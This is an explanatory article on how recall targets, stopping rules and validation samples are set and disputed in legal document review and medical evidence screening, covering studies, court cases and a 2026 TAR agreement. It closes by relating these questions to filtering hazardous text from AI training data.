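# How Much Recall Is Enough: Targets, Stopping Rules and Validation in Legal Document Review and Medical Evidence Screening, and Their Use for Filtering AI Training Data

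## Searching large collections without reading everything

Lawyers preparing for a trial and medical researchers summarizing the evidence on a treatment must both find nearly all the documents of a certain kind in a collection too large to read. In both fields, people commonly judge part of the collection, and a model trained on their judgments ranks or sorts the rest, so a large share of the documents goes unread. The main measure of how well this works is recall, the share of all wanted documents in a collection that a process finds (medical sources also call it sensitivity). Lawyers and medical researchers have argued for years over how much recall is enough and how to show that a search reached it. AI developers now face a version of the same problem when they remove dangerous text from their models' training data.

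### Discovery and systematic reviews

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other before trial. The requesting party describes the documents it wants, and the producing party searches its own files for them. A document that answers the request is responsive, and the producing party must hand it over unless it is privileged, for instance because it contains a lawyer's confidential advice. The requesting party normally sees only the documents handed over, not the full set of files searched. EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019), which more than fifty practitioners and experts drafted for judges and lawyers, note that the law requires a reasonable search, not a perfect one.

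*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, the 2012 case in which a court first approved computer-assisted review, involved over three million documents, according to The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023), a survey of court decisions by a legal research institute. EDRM/Duke Law cites estimates that document review accounts for 60% to 70% of the total cost of discovery. Review was still the most expensive part of discovery in July 2026, when *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review* (Guruli, 2026) described generative AI as one more option for lawyers to weigh alongside the older tools.

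Lawyers usually shrink the collection before anyone reads it, keeping only certain employees' files, certain dates, or documents that contain agreed search terms. Grossman and Cormack (2018) write in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* that even after this culling, irrelevant documents often outnumber relevant ones ten to one. (Maura Grossman is a lawyer and Gordon Cormack a computer scientist, and much of the research on the subject is theirs.) Culling also removes some relevant documents, and nobody can easily tell how many.

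In a systematic review, researchers try to gather all the research on a defined question, such as whether radiotherapy helps after a certain operation, and combine the results. *Study-based registers reduce waste in systematic reviewing* lists the usual steps: the team searches databases, removes duplicates, screens titles and abstracts, obtains the full text of the remaining records, screens again, extracts the data, synthesises them and writes the report. Screening here means deciding from the title and abstract whether a record may belong in the review.

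Searches for systematic reviews are made as extensive as possible to catch as many relevant studies as possible, as Arber, Wood and Miller explain in *Search strategy development*. They also return many irrelevant studies. For *The Current Position of Postoperative Radiotherapy for Salivary Gland Cancer*, a review on a fairly narrow topic, three authors independently screened 5,178 articles. It is normal for more than one person to screen the same articles. The *Cochrane Handbook*, a standard manual for health care reviews, recommends that two people screen titles and abstracts independently, though it accepts one, and it requires two for the final decision on the full text (quoted in Booth's *Study Selection*). This work takes time, and *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* cites an analysis of 195 reviews that took 67 weeks on average to write and publish.

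### One legal review, step by step

Technology-assisted review (TAR) is legal document review in which a model trained on human coding decisions ranks or sorts the documents. Coding a document means marking it as relevant or not.

In continuous active learning, one form of TAR, people review the documents the model ranks highest, and the model retrains on each decision. *Continuous Active Learning for TAR* (Grossman and Cormack, 2016) gives an example in which the task is to find every message relating to Apple Inc. among 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida.

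The lawyer starts with a plain search for "apple". Among the first results are a message about the addresses of Apple executives, which the lawyer marks relevant, and a message from a person named Jo A Apple, which the lawyer marks not relevant. From these two decisions, the model might treat "Steve Jobs" as evidence for relevance and "Mrs. Apple" as evidence against it, and it re-ranks the remaining emails. Next come a message about an event called Apple's Capital Kids Day and one about a group called Florida TechNet. Both are relevant, so the word "TechNet" gains weight. But the word soon brings up a message about state broadband that does not concern Apple. The lawyer rejects it, and the model reduces the word's weight.

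After the lawyer has reviewed 108 emails and accepted 70, the system shows one about money for technology in public schools. Apple may have been involved, but the email does not mention the company, so the lawyer has to decide what "relating to Apple" means. Rejecting the email keeps the search narrow, while accepting it would bring up more emails about school technology, whether or not they mention Apple. Human decisions therefore steer the search as well as measure it, and an early borderline call can change which documents anyone sees.

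The cycle continues until the system offers few or no relevant messages. Grossman and Cormack compare this to popping popcorn, where the pops come fast and then nearly stop. A lawyer who wants more assurance can read another hundred or thousand documents, try new search terms such as "iBook", ask the other side to suggest some, or check a random sample of what remains.

### One screening project, step by step

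Ranked screening of abstracts works in nearly the same way. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, simulated screening on finished reviews, revealing the original reviewers' decisions a few at a time. Each run began with 200 records drawn at random. A model trained on the single words and word pairs in those abstracts scored every unscreened record and selected the 20 with the highest scores to screen next. After each batch, the model was retrained and ranked the remaining records again.

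Suppose a live team does the same with 20,000 records, of which 500 (2.5%) belong in the review. The opening sample of 200 will contain about five wanted records on average, which gives the model a few examples to learn from. A random start is much less useful when wanted documents are rarer. If the Bush collection held 300 emails about Apple, a lawyer reading at random would have to read nearly a thousand emails to find one, which is why the legal example began with a search.

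From there the team reads down the list. Records that pass go on to full-text screening, where a person can still remove any that were included by mistake. No later step catches a record that was excluded by mistake, and a record the team never reaches is in effect excluded. A review that misses studies is more likely to reach a biased answer.

Reviewers save work by stopping early, but the right time to stop is harder to identify in a live review than in a replayed one. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen knew in advance which records were relevant, so they could see exactly when a run had reached, say, 95% recall. A live team can learn its true recall only by screening every record, which eliminates the saving.

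### TAR 1.0 and TAR 2.0

Continuous active learning is also called TAR 2.0. The older method, TAR 1.0, trains a model first and then sorts the whole collection once. Both labels began as marketing terms, and EDRM/Duke Law advise lawyers to ask instead how a product selects its training documents and how the team decides that training is complete.

Their guidelines compare the two on a collection of 200,000 documents, of which 20,000 are relevant. The team wants 80% recall, so it must find at least 16,000 of them. Under TAR 1.0, reviewers first code a random control set of 400 to 2,000 documents, which is used to measure the model's performance. They then code roughly as many again to train the model, and continue until its decisions on the control set no longer improve much. The team then freezes the model, scores all 200,000 documents and sets a cut-off score. Documents above the cut-off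 are the predicted relevant set, which lawyers may read before production or hand over based on the model's prediction. Reviewers read almost none of the documents below the cut-off.

Under TAR 2.0, the model keeps learning as people review documents, so there is no separate training stage and no frozen model. The team may first review a random sample to estimate how many relevant documents to expect. A person reads every document that ends up in the relevant set. That means reading at least 16,000 documents in this example, and more in practice, because some of the documents the model selects are irrelevant.

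A poorly trained model causes different problems in TAR 1.0 and TAR 2.0. A TAR 1.0 team can set the cut-off wherever it needs to for a given recall, so poor training mainly adds expense, because the team has to move the cut-off further down the ranking and include more irrelevant documents. A TAR 2.0 team with a poorly trained model has not yet found enough relevant documents and has to keep reading.

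The amount of review needed also depends on how rare relevant documents are. One version of TAR 1.0 that Grossman and Cormack describe enlarges the control set until it contains, for example, 70 relevant documents. If one document in ten is relevant, that takes about 700 documents. For the Apple emails, where 300 in 290,099 are relevant, it would take about 68,000. EDRM/Duke Law accordingly expect TAR 1.0 to need more review when relevant documents are scarce and TAR 2.0 to need more when they are plentiful, and don't call either one better. Grossman and Cormack prefer continuous active learning, which they developed, and cite their own study to say it has produced the best results in the scientific literature.

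### The measures

EDRM/Duke Law define the basic measures with an example. In a collection of one million documents, 100,000 are wanted. The software selects 200,000 documents, and 80,000 of those are wanted.

| | Wanted | Not wanted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected | 80,000 | 120,000 | 200,000 |
| Set aside | 20,000 | 780,000 | 800,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 80,000 out of 100,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of the selected documents that are wanted, here 80,000 out of 200,000, or 40%. Prevalence, which lawyers call richness, is the share of the whole collection that is wanted, here 10%. Raising recall usually lowers precision. Selecting the entire collection gives 100% recall but narrows nothing down, and precision falls to 10%, the same as the prevalence.

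The null set is the 800,000 documents that the process sets aside without anyone reading them. Elusion is the share of the null set that is wanted, here 20,000 out of 800,000, or 2.5%. The same search missed one wanted document in five. If the software had found only 5,000 wanted documents and still left 20,000 in a null set of 800,000, elusion would again be 2.5%, but recall would be 20%, so it is a mistake to infer high recall from low elusion. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen warn against the same error in screening, where a given share of wanted records among the unread means more misses when the unread pile is larger.

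Accuracy, the share of all documents that the process sorts correctly, is a worse measure. In the table it is 86% (80,000 correct selections plus 780,000 correct rejections). A process that selected nothing would score 90%, because correct rejections count as much as correct selections and are far more numerous when wanted documents are rare. In the Apple example, as Grossman and Cormack note, a lawyer could report 99.9% accuracy and 0.1% elusion without finding any relevant emails.

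Recall does not have this defect, but it is hard to determine. Its denominator includes the relevant documents that the search missed, and nobody has a list of those, so in practice people estimate recall from random samples. The estimate depends on a reference standard, the human judgments treated as correct, and people disagree about relevance more than one might expect. Recall also depends on which collection it is measured against. If keyword culling keeps 70% of the relevant documents and TAR finds 80% of those, a lawyer could truthfully report 80% recall for the TAR stage, but end-to-end recall, which covers every stage including the culling, is 56%. Grossman and Cormack complain that parties too often calculate recall only for the TAR stage, as if the other stages were flawless.

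### Hazard filters

A hazard filter removes text about dangerous capabilities, such as making biological weapons, from an AI model's training data. Several developers have publicly described theirs. The process resembles TAR 1.0 in that a classifier or a set of rules goes through a collection too large for staff to read, selects some documents and leaves the rest unread. But the filter removes the documents it selects, and the developer trains on the null set. Recall is the share of the hazardous text that the filter removes, and low precision means that it removes harmless text as well. When a legal search misses a responsive email, the requesting party doesn't get to use it, whereas a hazardous document that a filter misses stays in the training data, where the model can learn from it.

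### A target, a stopping point and a proof

Once lawyers and medical researchers began using models to choose which documents to leave unread, they had to agree on a recall target. It had to be below 100%, because perfect recall would mean reading nearly everything. Neither statistics nor the federal rules of procedure supply a figure.

They also needed a stopping rule, a rule for when people may stop reviewing a ranked list. Documents become less promising gradually down the list, so there is no natural place to stop. Guruli warns that teams that don't fix benchmarks in advance tend either to read long past the point of diminishing returns or to stop too soon.

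Reviewers also had to prove the result to someone with reason to doubt it. In a lawsuit, that person is the opponent, who cannot look inside the null set and knows that the side that ran and paid for the search may prefer that certain documents stay unfound. The usual evidence is a validation sample, a random sample of documents that people code after the review to estimate its recall. The strength of this evidence depends on the sample's size, which documents it is drawn from and who codes it.

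## What human reviewers achieve

Lawyers and medical researchers judged the new methods against the human review they would replace. Researchers had begun measuring human reviewers' recall well before TAR, and found that reviewers miss a lot of relevant material, often without knowing it.

### A search that satisfied the lawyers

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested STAIRS, an IBM full-text search program, on just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) from the defense of a large corporate lawsuit. Two defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into keyword searches. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request. They could ask for as many new searches as they liked, and a request was closed only when the lawyer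 stated in writing that the results were satisfactory.

Blair and Maron then looked for what the searches had missed. On most requests fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole database would have had to be very large. They instead sampled the parts of the unretrieved documents that they expected to be rich in relevant ones, and the lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. Across 40 requests, recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The true average may be lower, because nobody counted the relevant documents outside the sampled parts.

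Precision averaged 79%, so most of the documents the lawyers saw were relevant, but they could not see what their searches had missed. The searches missed documents mainly because people used different words for the same thing. People called the accident at the center of one request an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty", and those who might be to blame were the most likely to use a euphemism. The lawyers knew one system as "trap correction", but documents also called it the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours searching to find those names, and stopped because they ran out of time.

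This was a test of keyword searching, so it doesn't measure how well people do when they read every page. When Blair and Maron gave the lawyers some documents several times, the lawyers' judgments were almost perfectly consistent.

### Reading every document

The best-known evidence on full manual review comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of research trials run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In its 2009 Legal Track, eleven teams searched 836,165 Enron emails and attachments for documents responsive to mock discovery requests. They could use any mix of software and human reading. For each request, a senior lawyer made the final decision on what counted as responsive.

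To score the teams, TREC had volunteer law students and lawyers employed by professional review companies code a sample of about 7,000 documents per request. The teams could appeal any decision, and the senior lawyer ruled on the appeals. The corrected codes became the reference standard.

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, also used the uncorrected codes to estimate how the same reviewers would have done on the entire collection. They compared this estimate with the results of two of the teams, one from the legal search company H5 and the other Cormack's own at the University of Waterloo.

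| Request | Manual reviewers | Recall, manual | Recall, assisted | Precision, manual | Precision, assisted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepay transactions | Students | 75.6% | 77.8% | 5.0% | 91.2% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | Students | 79.9% | 67.3% | 26.7% | 88.4% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 25.2% | 86.5% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Destruction of documents | Professionals | 36.9% | 76.2% | 25.5% | 84.4% |
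| Football and gambling | Professionals | 79.0% | 76.1% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| Average | | 59.3% | 76.7% | 31.7% | 84.7% |

The assisted teams read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection. Their advantage in average precision was far too large to be due to chance. Their advantage in average recall came from two requests and was not statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that assisted review can match the recall of manual review while people read only a small fraction of the documents, but weaker evidence that it finds more of the relevant documents.

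Grossman and Cormack checked 211 documents that the professional reviewers had rejected but both the assisted team and the senior lawyer had accepted. They attributed 65% of these rejections to plain error, 31% to misreading the instructions, and only 4% to debatable relevance. One plain error was rejecting an email whose writer planned to be "shredding 'till 11am" when the request was about destroying documents. Grossman and Cormack made these classifications themselves, though, and they knew how the senior lawyer had ruled.

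Practicing lawyers have criticized the study. In *Humans Against the Machines*, Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021) object that people did much of the work in the "assisted" reviews, so the results cannot show that software alone beats lawyers. At Waterloo, a person read every document the team produced, so nobody can say how much of its high precision came from the algorithm. Grossman and Cormack also chose these two teams because they were the most likely to show that assisted review could beat manual review. The track's 24 submissions, which covered seven requests, averaged 41.4% recall, well below the manual reviewers' 59.3% on five requests.

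None of this refutes the study's title, which says only that assisted review "can be" better. Some readers drew a stronger conclusion. A federal magistrate judge in Nevada, in a 2014 order quoted by Grossman and Cormack, cited the study for the view that predictive coding is "far more accurate than human review".

Keeling and colleagues also had data from a real case, in which reviewers checked documents that a model had already selected. *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) identified a mistake in their first calculation, and Keeling and colleagues then published corrected figures. The reviewers had raised precision from about 78% to 86%, but lowered recall from 75% to about 72% by rejecting 57 of the 1,247 sampled documents that experts considered responsive. The two groups disagree about whether the gain in precision was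 worth the loss of recall.

### Screening alone and in pairs

Medical screeners appear to miss less. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) covers four evaluations of people who screened titles and abstracts without a second reviewer. Across 23 screenings by nine reviewers, the median share of relevant studies missed was 5%. The median was 3% for experienced reviewers and 13% for less experienced ones, but individual results ranged from 0 to 58%. The reviewer who missed 58%, or 11 of 19 studies, had a master's degree in public health and over two years of screening experience.

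Two of the evaluations recalculated the reviews' pooled results without the missed studies. The findings changed substantially in three of seven cases, all screened by that same person. Experienced reviewers screened the other four, and their misses made little or no difference.

The true miss rates may be higher than these. In three of the four evaluations, the reference standard was the list that two screeners had agreed on, so a study that both overlooked never counted as missed. But review teams also find studies through reference lists and trial registries, and these will include some that a screener missed.

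Gartlehner and colleagues compared one screener with two in a crowd-based randomized trial. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* reports that single screeners found 86.6% of the relevant studies (95% confidence interval 80.6% to 91.2%) and pairs found 97.5% (95.1% to 98.8%). If two screeners each missed 13.4% independently, and a study was lost only when both rejected it, the pair would miss 1.8%. The measured figure was 2.5%, so two people mostly miss different studies, which is why adding a second screener helps so much. However, single screening takes about 60% less time.

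Training also matters. In *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, online volunteers wrongly rejected 4 of 109 included studies. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, volunteers on the same kind of task found 109 of 123, or 89%. The review team thought the eligible trials were harder to recognize than usual and that five practice records were too few to train the volunteers.

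Waffenschmidt and colleagues suspect that some misses come from vague questions, which leave each screener to decide what is eligible. In one of the evaluations, the review with the narrowest question also had the best single-screening results. Discovery requests are often much vaguer, such as a request for everything that "relates to" a company's forecasts.

### When reviewers disagree about what is wanted

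Researchers often measure agreement between two reviewers by overlap, which is the number of documents both call relevant divided by the number at least one calls relevant. In a study by Ellen Voorhees that Grossman and Cormack discuss in their 2011 article, professional assessors overlapped by only 42% to 49%. Voorhees concluded that about 65% recall at 65% precision was a practical upper limit for any search system, because people agreed with each other no better than that.

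Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot had two teams re-review 5,000 documents from a merger investigation. The teams' selections overlapped by 28% with each other and by about 16% with the original production. One team had 77.1% recall when measured against the two teams' coding after a senior lawyer had settled their disagreements. The same team's decisions had 48.8% recall when measured against the original production.

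For example, suppose the lawyer running a case would mark 1,000 documents as wanted. An equally competent second reviewer, who codes the validation documents, would also mark 1,000, but the two agree on only 900. Each accepts 100 documents that the other rejects, so their overlap is 900 out of 1,100, or 82%, which is far higher than any of the figures above.

Now suppose a system reproduces the first lawyer's judgment perfectly and selects exactly those 1,000 documents. The second reviewer recognizes 900 of them and counts 100 others as missed. The perfect system appears to have 90% recall, and no improvement in its ability to follow the first lawyer will raise that number. A system that found 80% of the first lawyer's documents, spread evenly, would appear to have 72% if it selected none of the second reviewer's extra documents. In general,

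apparent recall = a × r + (1 − a) × e

where a is the share of the second reviewer's wanted documents that the first lawyer also wants, r is the system's recall on those shared documents, and e is the share of the second reviewer's other documents that the system happens to select.

If the second reviewer had rejected 100 of the lawyer's documents and added none, apparent recall would have stayed at 100% and precision would have dropped to 90%. Apparent recall falls because of the documents the second reviewer adds, and this becomes serious when wanted documents are rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 documents are wanted, and a reviewer recognizes all 1,000 but also wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, the reference standard gains 990 false entries and a perfect system appears to have about 50% recall. In the TREC request on prepay transactions, only 5% of the documents the students would have accepted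 were actually responsive, so without the appeals a perfect search would have appeared to have 5% recall.

Errors in the standard can also make a system's recall look higher than it is. If 100 of the 1,000 wanted documents use a code name that neither the system nor the reviewer recognizes, those documents are left out of the calculation. A system that finds the other 900 then has a measured recall of 100%, although its true recall is 90%.

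Researchers dispute how much of the disagreement is due to carelessness. Grossman and Cormack, in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, attribute most of it to human error. According to the e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012), William Webber and colleagues think relevance itself is partly fuzzy, which the analysis calls the "fuzzy lens problem". More careful coding would raise the limit on measurable recall only to the extent that carelessness causes the disagreement. TREC's appeals clearly helped, since the two assisted teams scored above Voorhees's limit. Even so, the official overview of the 2011 track, as quoted by eDiscovery Daily, described the best teams' recall as "about as high as might reasonably be measured".

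### A language model against contract lawyers

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison in which a generative AI tool, Relativity's aiR, reached 87.7% recall and the same vendor's older machine-learning tool reached 64.4%. The test used 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. An expert coded a random sample of 1,000 of them and found 73 responsive. Both recall figures are based on those 73 documents.

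In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that most of the gap came from the human reviewers. For the older tool, Redgrave had counted a document as found only if junior contract lawyers also coded it responsive. Those lawyers had rejected about a third of the documents that the expert accepted, so even a perfect ranking could not have scored above about 64%. For aiR, Redgrave had counted the model's selections directly.

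When contract lawyers made the final decisions for both tools, the older tool scored 64% and aiR 59.5%, compared with 97.2% and 88% without the lawyers. However, getting 97.2% would have meant handing over all 34,409 documents that the older tool had put forward for review, about three quarters of the collection. Cormack and Grossman conclude that the two tools were comparable on this task.

The expert also rejected 61% of the documents the contract lawyers accepted. If the lawyers' coding had been the reference standard, a system that copied the expert exactly would have had 39% recall.

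Cormack and Grossman also trained a conventional model on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions. Its overlap with the expert was 0.361, slightly higher than the lawyers' own 0.322. A stricter setting of aiR reached 0.421. A model trained on many decisions can average out some individual errors. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) makes a similar point about voting: the majority vote of three reviewers tends to agree with a fourth more often than any one of them does. These results come from one heavily publicized matter and 73 responsive documents, so small differences between the scores mean little.

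### From "no worse than people" to "good enough"

Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot argued that if lawyers accept human review as reasonable, they should also accept a computer review that does about as well for less money. This is a sound reason to change methods. If lawyers would have found 60% of the relevant documents, the opposing party loses little when a model finds 60% instead, as long as both reviews miss the same kinds of documents.

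Lawyers' acceptance of manual review does not show that 60% recall is enough, because many of them thought manual review was close to complete and might not have accepted it had they known the true figure. The argument also does not carry over to hazard filters, because nobody has ever screened a web-sized training set by reading it, so there is no accepted human practice to use as a baseline.

Whether a model matches human reviewers depends on which reviewers it is compared with. The TREC reviewers' recall ranged from 25% to 80%, and a single medical screener could miss nothing or more than half of the relevant studies. A model with 87% recall does as well as Gartlehner's single screeners but much worse than the pairs. A model often does at least as well as one hurried reader but worse than two careful ones, and the pair is the fairer benchmark where a miss has serious consequences. Scores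 can also be tied because of how recall is measured. If a third reviewer's coding caps every score at around 65%, a very good system and a mediocre one may look alike.

Human reviewers and models may also miss different kinds of documents. People's lapses are partly scattered, and a second reader recovers most of them. A model that has not learned that "Roman circle method" means trap correction may miss every document that uses the phrase, and running it again will not help. Two reviews can therefore both reach 80% recall while one deprives the opposing party of a scattered fifth of the evidence and the other deprives it of everything on one subject.

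## What recall litigants negotiate and courts accept

A party that reads only part of its files will miss some responsive documents, and its opponent wants to know how many it may miss before a judge orders another search. The federal rules require only that the search be reasonable. Lawyers have negotiated the limits themselves, and judges have mostly accepted their agreements.

### The legal standard

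Two parts of Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure set the standard. One, Rule 26(b)(1), lets a party demand only material that is relevant to a claim or defense, not privileged, and "proportional to the needs of the case". To judge proportionality, a court weighs the importance of the issues, the amount of money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the documents would help to resolve the dispute, and whether the burden of finding them outweighs the benefit.

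Rule 26(g) requires a lawyer to sign a discovery response. The signature certifies that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry and that the response is not unreasonable given the needs of the case. A lawyer who stops at 75% recall is in effect certifying that stopping there was reasonable.

Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, complain that federal courts have ruled on what counts as a successful search too rarely, and in terms too specific to each case, to give litigants a yardstick. (Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, the company that sells aiR.)

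Some judges apply the standard without any recall figure. In *Davine v. Golub* (2017), which The Sedona Conference surveys, the court let the defendants stop reviewing once they decided in good faith that the burden of continuing outweighed the benefit. Using TAR also does not oblige a party to search more widely. In *County of Cook v. Bank of America* (2019), the plaintiff argued that TAR had reduced the defendants' work enough for them to search more employees' files. The court denied the request. The defendants already had 36 lawyers working full time for three months and expected vendor bills of more than $1.3 million.

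### How courts came to accept TAR

The lawyers in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012) had already agreed to use TAR and were arguing about the details. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck approved its use because of that agreement, the size of the collection, the weakness of the alternatives, the cost, and the openness of the process. The defendant had offered to show the plaintiffs the non-privileged documents it used to train the software.

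Peck set no recall target. He wrote in the opinion, which Ahmadia and colleagues quote, that a court probably cannot approve a stopping point until the software is trained and someone has checked its results. Before then, no one can see where the ranking drops from highly relevant documents to marginal ones.

In 2015 Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* that it was now "black letter law", meaning settled, that courts will let a producing party use TAR if it wants to. Peck also thought it wrong to hold TAR to a higher standard than keyword searching or manual review, because lawyers would avoid TAR if they expected to spend more arguing about it than it saved them. Few lawyers had ever measured the recall of a keyword search, so if courts applied his view strictly, TAR users would have to provide less proof than most of them now agree to.

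In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the plaintiff wanted the city to use TAR, but the city preferred keywords. Judge Peck agreed that TAR was generally cheaper and better, and that keywords might well miss more, but he refused to order TAR because the city only had to make a reasonable search, not the best possible one. He wrote that TAR might one day be so common that refusing to use it would be unreasonable, but that it had not yet reached that point.

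Other judges have followed *Hyles*, often citing The Sedona Conference's principle that responding parties are best placed to choose how to search their own files. In the *Mercedes-Benz Emissions* case (2020), a special master, appointed by the court to manage such disputes, let the carmaker keep its keywords but warned that later complaints about their cost would get little sympathy. The Sedona Conference found only three decisions in which a court ordered a party to use TAR, all in cases where discovery had already gone badly.

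A party gives up much of this freedom when it signs an agreement about how it will search. In *Progressive v. Delaney* (2014), an insurer had agreed to have people review all 565,000 documents that matched a list of search terms. It fell behind and switched to TAR without telling the other side, expecting to find 70% to 80% of the relevant documents. The court rejected the switch and ordered the insurer to hand over everything that matched the terms, apart from privileged documents. The judge said the court would have approved a TAR plan without hesitation if the parties had agreed to it openly at the start.

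### Where 70% to 80% comes from

Landow Aviation's *Memorandum in Support of Motion for Protective Order* (2012) is an early public argument for a figure in this range. Landow ran a jet center at Dulles airport, where three hangars collapsed in a snowstorm in February 2010. It faced claims from several insurers and held an estimated two million or more documents. Other parties objected to its plan to use predictive coding, an early name for TAR, so it asked a Virginia court for permission. Its lawyers compared three ways of finding potentially relevant documents.

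| Method | Expected recall | Expected effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People read everything | about 60% | 20,000 hours and $2 million |
| Keyword search | about 20% | less than reading everything |
| Predictive coding | 75% or more | under two weeks, at about a hundredth of the cost of reading everything |

Landow reasoned that if human reviewers find 59.3% of the relevant documents on average, a process that finds 75% must be acceptable. Landow promised to test random samples from both the documents the software selected and those it rejected, and to continue the process if recall was below 75%.

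This is an advocate's document, and its evidence is thin. The figures for human reading and predictive coding are Grossman and Cormack's averages for five mock requests, and the 20% is Blair and Maron's result from a single lawsuit. None came from Landow's own files. Landow's lawyers had tried some proposed keywords on three employees' documents and found, for example, that 85% of the documents containing "inspection" were irrelevant. That is evidence of low precision, but it doesn't measure how much the keywords would miss.

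The 75% recall also covered only the first stage. Landow's lawyers would then read the selected documents and decide which to hand over. If they rejected a third of the responsive documents they read, as the contract lawyers in Redgrave's test did, recall would fall from 75% to 50%.

Two weeks after Landow filed the brief, the court allowed it to use predictive coding. Similar recall figures appear in later cases. The judge in *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems* (2020) said 85% was within the typical range for TAR, and the parties in the *Diisocyanates* antitrust case told their special master that 70% to 80% was generally acceptable. The Sedona Conference concludes that the range of acceptable recall is fairly established, while acceptable precision varies widely from case to case.

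The 70% to 80% recall range is therefore a custom. It started from what assisted review could achieve and from a comparison with human reviewers, and each new agreement makes the next one easier to defend. None of these litigants derived it from the harm that missing 20% to 30% of the relevant documents might do. Missing them may not matter much in most lawsuits, because several emails often show the same fact, but it matters a great deal when one document would decide the case.

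### Paying for higher recall

The airlines and their passengers in the *Domestic Airline Travel* antitrust case agreed on a minimum recall of 75%. They also agreed that the producing party would aim higher if it could do so with reasonable extra training and reasonable precision. One business day before the deadline, a defendant reported 85% recall and 58% precision. The plaintiffs recalculated these figures from the defendant's own validation sample and got 97.4% recall and 16.7% precision, and the defendant admitted the mistake.

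The production had easily beaten the recall target, but the plaintiffs were worse off. If the collection held 1,000 responsive documents, the plaintiffs would have received about 1,470 documents at the reported recall and precision, 850 of them responsive. At the true rates, they would have received about 5,830, 974 of them responsive, so they would have had to read about four times as many documents to gain 124 responsive ones.

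In the real case the excess was millions of documents, and the plaintiffs' 70 reviewing lawyers could not finish in time. The defendant argued that the plaintiffs had wanted high recall without caring about precision and had received what they negotiated. The judge cited the agreement's wording on reasonable precision and gave the plaintiffs more time, as The Sedona Conference recounts. They still had to read everything, since the only alternative was for the defendant to start again. If an agreement sets only a minimum recall, the producing party can meet it by handing over too many documents, which shifts the cost of review to its opponent.

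In *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems*, the cost of TAR shifted to Lawson, the requesting party, because Lawson asked for too much. The two sides were disputing keywords when Lawson demanded that Spirit, an aircraft parts maker, use TAR. Spirit agreed but reserved the right to ask that Lawson pay for it. Spirit's first pass through about 322,000 documents reached 68.5% recall. Lawson insisted on 75% to 85%, and Spirit agreed to 80%. When Spirit stopped and measured, it had reached 85%.

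Lawson then asked for another 1,850 documents that first-level reviewers had looked at but second-level reviewers had not. By then Spirit had spent $600,000 and only 3.3% of the collection was responsive, so each responsive document had cost about $60 to find. The judge refused the request, saying that Lawson was in effect demanding 100% recall, and later ordered Lawson to pay 80% of the TAR costs. Ahmadia and colleagues put the total cost of the process at $791,700.

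The judge in *Lawson* shifted the costs because Lawson had pressed for TAR when what it was likely to find no longer justified the expense. The judge did not fault the 80% target itself, although the case is sometimes read as a warning to anyone who asks for more recall. A party that wanted 85% recall from a richer collection might have fared better.

### The Zelis agreement, step by step

In July 2026 the parties to an antitrust case asked a federal judge in Massachusetts to approve a TAR agreement. The defendants are Zelis, a health care payments company, and five health insurers. A month earlier the two sides had filed competing versions, which differed on whether to allow TAR 1.0, how to check the search terms and how to validate the results. The compromise, attached to their *Joint Progress Report* (2026), shows what experienced lawyers on both sides of a large case now consider acceptable.

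The producing party first applies agreed search terms, and only documents that match them (with their attachments) go into the TAR process. Files with too little usable text, such as photographs and recordings, go to human reviewers instead. The producing party then chooses between TAR 1.0 and TAR 2.0.

Under the agreement's TAR 1.0 procedure, subject-matter experts code a random control set of 2,000 documents, and reviewers code a separate random set of at least 1,750 to start training the model. Training continues until the producing party concludes that the model has reached 70% recall with at least 60% precision. Such a precision minimum would have prevented the *Domestic Airline* problem. The agreement sets no precision minimum for TAR 2.0, where people read the documents before they are produced.

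Under the agreement, a review may stop when the producing party reasonably concludes that more reading is unlikely to turn up enough responsive documents, or important enough ones, to justify the work. The last three or four batches must also contain at least 1,000 documents in total, of which no more than "ten to fifteen percent" may be responsive. The model must retrain at least three times during those batches, so that a temporary drop in responsive documents under an outdated ranking does not end the review. The percentage range leaves room for argument. If 120 of the last 1,000 documents are responsive, one side can cite the 15% figure to stop and the other can cite the 10% figure to continue.

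Before stopping its review, the producing party notifies the requesting party and hands over the responsive documents from the last two batches. The requesting party can then use those documents to judge whether the review is worth continuing.

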